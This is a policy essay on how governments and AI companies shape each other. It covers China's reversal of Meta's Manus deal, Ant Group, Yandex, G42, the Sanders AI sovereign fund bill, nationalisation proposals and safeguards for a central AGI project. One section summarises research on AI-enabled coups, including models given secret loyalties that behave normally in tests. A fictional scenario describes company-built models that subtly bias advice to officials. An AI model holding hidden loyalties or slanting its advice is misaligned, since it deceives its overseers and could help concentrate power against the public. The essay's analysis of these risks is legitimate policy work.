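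Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus in January 2026. In March they barred two co-founders from leaving China, and on 27 April the state planning agency ordered the companies to undo the completed purchase. On 11 August Manus said it was becoming independent again, and ChinaTechNews.com's *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that some users stood to lose their data in the process. The order had more effect than a Financial Times source had predicted. According to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, the source expected it to serve mainly as a warning because a finished deal is so hard to reverse.

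China had no authority over Butterfly Effect as a Singaporean company, but it had other means of pressure, so the company's legal address gave it little protection. The founders were within China's reach, and Thubron notes in *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns* that the company had kept engineering and research staff in Beijing and Wuhan. Meta also sold more than $18 billion of advertising to customers in China in 2024, which may have given it another reason to comply.

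The order alarmed founders and investors who had hoped to avoid both governments by "Singapore-washing", or moving a Chinese company to Singapore before selling it (Small (2026), in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*). Officials also reportedly told ByteDance, Moonshot and StepFun not to accept American investment without approval. Exit may still be possible, and future founders probably know that a team that had moved everyone abroad and stayed there would have been much harder to reach.

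### What Ant Group's wealth could not buy

Some theories of democratisation expect a new elite to seek protection against the ruler. In 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, had more to protect than almost anyone. He controlled Ant Group, whose payment app, Alipay, had about a billion users. Ant was about to raise some $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history.

| Date | Event |
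|---|---|
| 24 October 2020 | Ma tells a conference in Shanghai that regulators stifle innovation and that banks think like pawnshops |
| 2–3 November 2020 | Regulators summon Ma, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspends the sale two days before trading is due to start |
| April 2021 | Regulators fine Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power and order Ant to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision |
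| January 2023 | Ma gives up control of Ant, and his share of the votes falls from over 50% to about 6% |
| July 2023 | Regulators fine Ant about $1 billion; a share buyback values it at $79 billion, compared with $313 billion before the cancelled sale |

The government had a legitimate reason to intervene. Ant had arranged more than 2 trillion yuan of loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks would have suffered most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. A cautious regulator in a democracy might have demanded changes too. The lending risk is a weaker explanation for the timing, because regulators had approved the sale only weeks before Ma's speech. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping personally decided to stop the sale.

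Ma's wealth protected him up to a point. He was never charged with a crime, and he spent months of 2022 in Tokyo. But he could not take Alipay's users or licences with him, and his money gave him no court or legislature where he could challenge the decision. The People's Daily had revealed in 2018 that he was a party member, but membership evidently gave him no right to contradict the party in public.

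Ma's case is a strong test of whether one very rich man could defy the party, but it provides little evidence about whether a new elite wants democracy, because Ma had asked for lighter financial rules, not elections. Other entrepreneurs might have wanted more, but they had just seen how little chance they would have, and the theory predicts that people won't rebel when they expect to lose.

After several years of weak private investment, the party tried to reassure entrepreneurs. In February 2025, Xi held a televised meeting with business leaders, including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. A law passed that year confirmed the place of private companies in the economy. The party needed the growth these companies produced, but it gave entrepreneurs no power to enforce its assurances.

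### Cameras after protests

Technology companies can also make a regime more secure by selling to it. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied this in the market for facial recognition in China. Their data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, and nearly 3 million government purchases between 2013 and 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. The study had three stages:

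1. It compared the dates of protests with the dates of purchases. Local authorities bought more facial recognition, and more high-resolution cameras to use with it, in the quarter after unrest.
2. It tested whether the purchases reduced later protest. A simple comparison would mislead, because the places that bought most were those with the most unrest to begin with. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest. Conditions that normally brought people onto the streets produced less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of the technology.
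3. It followed the suppliers. They produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a contract than before it, including products for commercial customers.

The second result is the least certain, because the weather gives only indirect evidence of what the cameras did. The unrest data also come from news reports, so the cameras would look more effective than they were if officials who bought them became better at suppressing news of protests too. The first and third results are easier to believe, since governments and companies recorded the purchases and the software.

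The study offers some support for Drago and Laine's fear that AI surveillance could remove the threat of an uprising. It also suggests why an AI company's owners might not press for democracy. If police contracts help a company improve the products it sells to everyone else, the ruler is a valuable customer, even though the ruler might also seize the company's property. However, the evidence covers cameras and software from the 2010s, and a company that mainly sells a chatbot to consumers may gain much less from repression.

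### Are the companies already part of the military?

Many American officials and analysts think China's AI companies help its military. China has promoted "military-civil fusion" as a national strategy since the 2010s, and a 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, a model developer, on its trade blacklist for helping to modernise the Chinese military. That June a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was assisting China's armed forces and that its name appeared more than 150 times in the purchasing records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the defence industry.

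Triolo disagrees and writes that there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the military-industrial complex. He contrasts this with the Pentagon's use of American models and Anthropic's engineers at the National Security Agency. He advises companies on Chinese technology policy, so his clients might welcome his conclusion, but American officials who want tighter export controls have an interest in the opposite one.

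DeepSeek's name in military records is weaker evidence of cooperation with the PLA than it seems. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's models, so the PLA can use them without the company's help or knowledge. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military tool on Meta's Llama model. Their use of Llama was not taken as evidence that Meta worked for the PLA. A model that DeepSeek trained for the PLA, or DeepSeek engineers working on PLA bases, would be evidence of the company's involvement.

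The evidence is better for companies that sell hardware. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) compared Nvidia's list of more than 120 Chinese partners with government purchasing records. Since 2022, at least 23 had won bids to supply universities, companies and laboratories that the United States has blacklisted for military ties. One buyer was a unit of the PLA. The average contract was worth only about $250,000, and the records don't show what the winners delivered. Nvidia replied that a company can join its partner network without receiving any products from it. These suppliers do business with the military, but they don't train leading models.

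The lack of similar records for AI labs only modestly supports Triolo's claim, because Chinese purchasing data hide the names of sensitive buyers. His claim is strongest on who gives the orders, because the bodies involved are civilian. The state planning agency dealt with Manus, financial regulators dealt with Ant, and the internet regulator approves models. In September 2026 the internet regulator was also investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Claude, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by Internetua, a Ukrainian news site. The army might still get whatever it asked for, but probably through the party, which also commands the army.

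Foreign governments may not care which part of the Chinese state controls an AI company. In October 2026 the US government banned DeepSeek from federal agencies, citing its servers in China and the risk that the Chinese state could obtain sensitive data (Chan 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). China's intelligence law is enough to justify that worry, whether or not DeepSeek has worked with the military.

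Triolo thinks Beijing would consider harsher measures if an indispensable company resisted its guidance, if a model caused a serious incident, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan. It could also do so if there were evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold first, or if Chinese companies used foreign computing that it couldn't supervise. He expects Beijing to begin with tighter licences, compulsory access to models and direct instructions, and to seize a company only if these failed.

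### Yandex and G42

The Russian government could still influence Yandex, the country's largest search company, even though its parent company was in the Netherlands and its shares were listed on Nasdaq. In 2009 the state bank Sberbank received a golden share that let it block the sale of a large stake. In 2019, when parliament was considering a limit on foreign ownership, Yandex gave similar powers to a new foundation, which could also block some transfers of data and technology.

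After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Yandex sold its news service to a state-controlled company. In 2024 its Dutch parent sold the whole Russian business for about $5 billion to a group of Russian investors that included Yandex managers. Yandex had been worth around $30 billion at its 2021 peak, and Russian rules required foreign sellers to accept a discount of at least half. Foreign shareholders lost most of their money under terms set by the state, although it did not nationalise the company.

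Some of Yandex did escape Russian control. The Dutch parent kept several small businesses, a data centre in Finland and more than a thousand employees, many of whom had left Russia. It renamed itself Nebius, and in 2025 it signed a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft with computing power. The engineers could start again abroad, but the search engine stayed in Russia with its Russian users and advertisers. This helps to explain why the Chinese government wants to know where its engineers travel.

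Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and the president's brother, chairs the country's leading AI company, G42, so its rulers hardly need to control it from outside. An Abu Dhabi state fund owns shares in G42, as does Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and received a board seat. Emiratis whom the authorities have put on the voters' list can elect half the members of a national council, but the council only advises.

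It was the American government that made G42 change course. G42 needed Nvidia's chips, and the American government worried that Chinese companies might gain access to them. By early 2024 G42 had begun removing Chinese equipment and had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42. A foreign state that controls something essential to a company can therefore change what the company does, even when a ruling family partly owns it.

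### Can a democracy learn from these cases?

Technology wealth grew enormously in all three countries, but none of them democratised, and Russia became more authoritarian during Yandex's best years. This is strong evidence against the view that technology wealth brings democracy by itself, but weaker evidence against theories that also require a popular threat to those in power. The three governments also got what they wanted from their technology companies mostly without nationalising them.

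Looking only at autocracies that have large AI companies today exaggerates the problem, because it leaves out countries that democratised while growing rich on technology. South Korea and Taiwan were both building electronics industries when they moved towards free elections in the late 1980s. Their governments had closely directed private companies through cheap credit and licences, and that did not prevent the change. These cases show that democracy can follow state steering and technology wealth, but not that electronics caused it, since student protest, a growing middle class and American pressure all contributed.

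The three countries don't show what happens when such wealth arises in an established democracy, because their rulers already controlled the courts and television, or were taking control of them, when the companies became important. A US president who wanted to copy their methods would have to remove obstacles that Xi did not face, such as the judge who ruled for Anthropic. China halted Ant's record share sale, apparently because its founder had criticised regulators in a speech, whereas Anthropic held a larger sale even after suing the US government.

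## Would closer ties between the state and AI companies give the public more control?

The Chinese state directs its AI companies closely, but that gives Chinese citizens no more say over AI. State control gives the public control only where citizens can direct the officials who exercise it. In a democracy, closer ties could give the public more control if elected bodies used those ties to direct the companies. But the companies might instead gain control of the state, or a leader or the armed forces might use the companies against the voters.

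### Half the shares

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would require AI companies with yearly sales above $200 million to give the government half their shares as a one-off tax, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth must benefit humanity. That argument supports sharing the wealth with people all over the world, since they wrote the texts that the companies used, but the bill's fund would pay only Americans.

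A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes. According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the president would nominate the members from a list that Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These goals will often conflict, for example when a profitable model replaces workers, so the commission could defend almost any decision by citing one of them.

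Voters would therefore have only indirect control. The summary provides for ethics rules but mentions no protection for commissioners against dismissal. A president who could dismiss them at will, as Trump dismissed three members of the privacy board in 2025, might end up deciding how the public's votes are cast.

Owning half the shares also might not give the fund half the votes. At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. If the founders kept it, the fund would hold half of the remaining votes, or just under 25% of the total, and a separate trust would still choose most of the directors. The summary requires companies to hand over equity "in exact proportion" to what is outstanding, which presumably means half of every class of share, but it is hard to see how this would work for a class that consists of one share. The Treasury secretary, who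 serves the president, would write the detailed rules and so might settle the question.

The bill would also tax companies that moved their headquarters abroad if their managers stayed in the United States or most of their shareholders remained the same. Critics quoted by The Center Square still expect companies to go offshore. The rule would probably keep existing companies subject to the tax, but founders could start new ones in other countries. A start-up with $190 million in sales would also have an incentive to stop growing, because its owners would lose half the company if sales reached $200 million.

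The bill calls the tax an excise, but the companies would probably argue that it is either a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population, or a taking of property, which requires compensation. The bill would first need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

### What a dividend would buy

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since a 5% dividend on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million people.

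But the fund would need $350 billion in cash every year, and AI companies normally reinvest most of their earnings. If the fund raised the money by selling 5% of its shares each year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years and 25% after thirteen and a half, and the public would lose votes with each sale. The public could keep its votes and still get the cash only if the companies paid very large dividends, which would leave them less to spend on data centres.

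The senator's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if they lost value. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would have no investment to lose. But the public, owning half the companies, would bear half of any fall in their value, and the yearly payments would shrink too.

The smaller stakes that officials and companies discussed in 2026 would bring in much less. OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake. At the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 per American. A fund that paid out 5% of that value each year would send each person about $6 a year.

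A 5% government stake in an AI company might give the public a little power over it if the shares carry votes, but none if they don't. In 2021 an investment fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares won three seats on the company's board because much larger shareholders supported its candidates. A government could try the same at an AI company, but it would fail wherever the founders can outvote everyone else.

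Alaska's fund, which the bill's summary cites as a model, paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. It shows that a state can share income from a resource for decades. But the payments give Alaskans no say over what oil companies do.

### Public laboratories and confiscation

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors give up on them. They doubt that either company can stay profitable, because a model is expensive to train, loses its value within months and competes with free ones. If the companies failed, the government would turn their research arms into national laboratories under congressional oversight. Local or regional bodies would run the computing, as they run water and electricity. The laboratories would take no advertising money and would train only on properly licensed data.

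Waiting for a crash would make the purchase far cheaper. A bankruptcy court could also release the companies from many of their long-term contracts. But no crash had happened by the end of 2026. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion three months after the proposal appeared.

Funding would still be a problem after a crash. Schneier and Sanders put the whole federal research budget at $200 billion, just over a quarter of what four technology companies planned to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. Schneier and Sanders would save money by ending duplicate training runs and paying researchers like civil servants. They accept that some researchers would leave, but the laboratories' value might depend on those people.

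A public laboratory would also not be independent of the government. Several national laboratories design nuclear weapons for it. Anthropic could refuse to let the Department of War use its models for mass surveillance because it was a separate company with a contract. A federal agency would have no such contract, so only the law and the agency's own officials could stop the president from ordering it to help with surveillance. If Congress had not yet passed an adequate surveillance law, nationalisation would remove one of the few obstacles to mass surveillance.

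Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take over AI companies without waiting for a crash or paying their owners. He considers AI a weapon of mass destruction and its ownership a question of sovereignty, and he sees the Defense Production Act as the way to take control. The act has not let the government requisition property since 1953. Even if it still did, using it would remove the owners without giving citizens a vote, because the act gives its powers to the president, who commands the security state that Ackerman worries AI companies are embedding themselves in.

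Governments can also build public AI alongside private companies. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. Switzerland's Apertus, which two universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, is open down to its training data, so anyone can check what its developers did. It is far less capable than the leading American models and gives the Swiss no power over OpenAI. But Switzerland now has a model that no company can withdraw, and some public employees who know how to build one. Both would help a legislature when companies claim that a rule is impossible to follow.

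### Thierer's objections

Adam Thierer of R Street objects to every form of public ownership, including small stakes. He argues that officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support, and that companies would compete for officials' favour instead of for customers. He expects this to slow innovation and weaken the United States against China. He also fears that officials would use the government's stakes to influence the output of AI models.

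His best evidence on favouritism is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter chose to run it, concluded that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers. But the board never owned an airline, so the example counts against any agency that can decide who may compete, including one that licenses AI models, and not against state ownership in particular.

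Thierer's argument about speech has the same problem. He says that Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage Carr disliked. The commission holds no shares in those broadcasters. This is good evidence that officials will abuse discretion over companies that publish information, but a public stake would only add to a power they already have.

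Thierer reports that the Trump administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open, which he considers political interference. The plant's workers might call it public control, since a private owner would have closed it. But the administration decided alone, without a vote in Congress or a published standard that other plants could rely on.

A government can reduce political interference in companies it partly owns by keeping politicians out of their business decisions. Norway's state owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor but leaves commercial decisions to the board. Norwegians get most of the profits but have little direct say in how the company runs. A public fund that owned shares in AI companies would face the same trade-off, because any rule that stopped politicians from using the shares for favours would also prevent voters from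 controlling the companies through them.

Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulations. A tax could fund the same dividend without giving officials influence over a particular company, and a law that applied to every developer would be harder to use as a favour or a threat. This seems a better route to public control than shares, provided Congress passes such a law. Congress had not done so by the end of 2026, and companies can lobby against a law just as they can lobby a government that owns their shares.

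### Have the companies captured the state?

Naudé thinks that closer ties will mainly benefit the technology elite. In his account, the big technology companies have run out of easy profits in their old markets and are turning to the military, which they reach by gaining influence over politicians. The alliance then damages democracy:

- Private data collection merges with the state's power to coerce people.
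- AI changes warfare, through autonomous weapons and targeting based on mass data.
- Secrecy protects the work from Congress and the public.
- The companies can suppress criticism of the military on their own platforms.

Later revenue figures undercut his economic explanation. In November 2025 he thought that most of AI's profit potential was already gone, and cited revenue of about $2 billion for OpenAI. A year later Anthropic alone had a run rate of $81 billion. Its contract with the Pentagon had been worth up to $100 million a year, or about 0.1% of that. The leading AI developers don't depend on the armed forces for growth, though companies such as Palantir depend on them much more.

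Naudé's point about secrecy is more convincing and doesn't depend on profits falling. Citizens can't object to a use of AI they don't know about, whether the company or the government benefits more from it. The American surveillance court's unpublished ruling of March 2026 similarly left most members of Congress uninformed.

He also describes how the companies gain influence. Six technology companies spent $61.5 million on lobbying in 2024 and employed nearly 300 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress. These figures don't show whether the lobbying worked. The phone calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks in May 2026 are better evidence of influence, because Trump then weakened his executive order on testing, though he may already have agreed with them about competition from China. But executive orders, unlike most federal regulations, don't require a public comment period,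 so people who wanted the longer review had no equivalent chance to argue for it.

Companies also write proposed laws. Ackerman, citing Politico, describes a draft bill from Anthropic under which regulators could block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Other laws would still apply below that threshold, so Ackerman is unfair to read the bill as permission to kill up to 50 people. But Anthropic would have chosen the point at which a regulator may overrule it, and a legislature with few experts of its own might not know whether that threshold is reasonable.

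The administration also acted against AI companies' interests. It excluded Anthropic from military work and tightened the rules on Nvidia's chips, which a fully captured state would not have done. The companies had privileged access to a few people, above all the president. That access was enough to weaken a measure they disliked, but not to protect every company from every agency.

### What the Pentagon can't easily replace

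A company can have influence over the government without political allies if the government depends on its products. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that in late October it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. The military was using OpenAI's models more but struggling to remove Claude from important systems.

Toh and Mullins think the dependence extends beyond a single model. In 2018 Google left Project Maven, which used AI to find military targets, after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir took over the contract. Taxpayers financed the resulting platform, the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the armed forces. It combines data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web with tools that recommend targets, and language models such as Claude are only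 one component.

The Pentagon can replace an AI model more easily than the platform that organises its data. Project Maven continued after Google left, and the Pentagon kept using AI after Anthropic's refusal. Palantir has a stronger position because any new model would need the data its platform organises. Whoever owns that platform can influence which models the army uses and how easily an outsider can check them.

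Toh and Mullins want the government to build and maintain more of these data systems itself, even if that costs more at first. They point out that officials set prices and allocated materials for private arms makers in the Second World War, but that from the late 1970s the government gave up much of the expertise this required. More in-house expertise would make it harder for companies to capture the Pentagon, but it would give the public more control only if Congress and the courts could also see how the department used its new independence.

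A fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours shows how a company could capture a body set up to supervise it. The government puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. One company gets three of the nine seats and also provides the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president wants to block the company's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict a collapse, and the president drops the attempt. The models are subtly biased towards the company, but nobody else has a model good enough to detect the bias.

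The company doesn't need a majority on the council, because it controls the advice. AT&T's managers had a similar advantage over the Post Office in 1918. Officials could protect themselves by getting advice from several suppliers or a public laboratory, but in this scenario one company is far ahead, so no other adviser would be good enough.

### How a leader could use the companies against voters

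Democracies normally rely on people to obstruct a leader who tries to seize power. Soldiers refuse to fire, officials leak plans, and others enforce judges' orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove a leader's need for these people. They describe several ways this could happen, and closer ties between the state and AI companies would affect each differently.

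A head of state could insist on military and administrative AI systems that follow the leader's orders rather than the law. Closer state control makes this easier because the government, as the customer, specifies what the systems should do. An elected government might not even need the army, since it could replace reluctant civil servants with AI and use the AI to gradually weaken courts, opponents and the press.

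Someone inside a company could also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but later served that person. Models that it helped to build might inherit the loyalty. Government inspectors could reduce this danger if they were not involved in the scheme.

Finally, a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them for strategy, persuasion or cyberattacks. Such exclusive access would be more likely if a government ran a secret programme or a company stopped selling its best model.

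Nobody has used AI to carry out a coup, and the argument that someone could relies on systems much more capable and autonomous than those of 2026. 80,000 Hours notes that coups in mature democracies are extremely rare. But they may be rare because so many people have to take part, so the past is a poor guide if AI removes that requirement. 80,000 Hours also warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. For example, the power to order changes to a model would help inspectors guard against a dishonest company, but a dishonest government could abuse it.

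One proposed defence is to train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should. But it is unclear who would decide which orders are unlawful, since a court couldn't rule in the middle of an operation. After the September 2026 ruling against Anthropic, the Department of War might also have a reason to exclude a company that built in this safeguard on its own initiative. Congress could resolve that conflict by legally requiring every supplier to include the safeguard.

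### One project or several?

Aschenbrenner's merged national effort would put the most capable AI under a single organisation. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, compares this with leaving development to several competing projects. It shares two authors with *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two papers do not independently support the same worry.

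| | One central project | Several competing projects |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | Much less, though teams inside the project may compete | More, though companies may also compete to look safe |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips could increase the American lead, but China might respond by centralising too | Less pooling, but also less provocation |
| Theft of model weights | Fewer systems to defend, but a more tempting target | More systems to defend, possibly with government help |
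| Public access to the best models | No rival forces the project to sell them | Companies sell them to keep up with each other |
| Independent centres of power | One, closely tied to the government | Several |

Forethought finds it very unclear whether a single project would be better or worse overall, but tentatively judges it worse because it would concentrate power. A central project could widen access by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, but the project's leaders could reverse this policy. A company in a competitive market has to sell good models to survive, whatever its leaders would prefer.

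The dispute with Anthropic complicates the case for having several AI projects. Competition stopped one company from dictating terms to the government, but it also let the government look for a more compliant supplier. Having several companies therefore protects well against any one of them, but less well against a government that needs only one of them to agree. The companies would restrain the government better if a law prohibited the same uses for all of them.

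In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) favours a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, which he argues could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project led by one state or by big technology companies. Allied governments could object if an American president misused a shared system, and their objections would matter more if they hosted some of the data centres. But citizens of each country would have less influence over the partnership, because many governments would have to agree to change it.

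Belfield expected training to become too expensive for almost every company in the world. Costs did rise, but the largest companies kept paying them, so in 2026 expense alone gave governments little reason to merge those companies.

### Safeguards for a central project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how the United States could centralise AGI development more safely, but takes no position on whether it should. Her most important proposal for public control is a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress. Decisions such as training a new model or giving an existing one more permissions would need the board's approval.

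The other safeguards are meant to get bad news to the people who can act on it. Technical teams would report regularly, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. An employee who disagreed with a safety decision could have a representative argue the case anonymously, and someone would have to resolve the disagreement. A team separate from the people managing the risk of catastrophe would estimate how large that risk is.

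For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A faster warning to the president helps if the danger comes from the AI or a foreign state, but if the danger is the president, the warning would also have to reach Congress or a court. She does want the project to prepare for internal power grabs, but a plan that the project's leaders control may fail when it is needed.

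Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it. A board's legal authority depends on whether other institutions can enforce it. 80,000 Hours suggests giving trusted outsiders, such as Congress and independent auditors, access to the best models so they could detect misuse. The checks would then depend less on the project's honesty, but each additional copy or account would also give thieves another way to reach the models.

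### Which safeguards exist today?

At the end of 2026, no country was publicly known to have merged its leading AI developers into one project, so none had a complete set of these safeguards. Some had parts of them, mostly to protect the public from companies and accidents.

| Safeguard | Nearest existing example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests before release | Voluntary tests in the United States and Britain; compulsory checks in China | A company can decline the voluntary tests, and China's mostly cover political and social content |
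| Duties to assess risks and report incidents | The EU's AI Act; a Californian law of 2025 | They give citizens no vote on what a company builds |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | The same Californian law; EU rules on whistleblowers | A Californian law can't authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets |
| Human judgement over the use of force | A Pentagon directive of 2023 on autonomous weapons | It is a department policy, which the department can change |
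| A public model that companies don't control | Switzerland's Apertus | It is much less capable than the leading private models |
| Compulsory audits for secret loyalties | None publicly known | Companies decide whether and how to look for them |
| A board with binding power over a national AI project | None; the Atomic Energy Commission of 1946 is a precedent | The commission worked largely in secret, and its members were presidential appointees |

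The Democratic proposals for 2027 would strengthen some of this, for example by requiring independent evaluation and the ability to shut systems down. That ability would protect the public if a company lost control of an AI system, but it would also let a president switch off a service that opponents or journalists relied on, unless the law limited the reasons for a shutdown and let a court review the order quickly.
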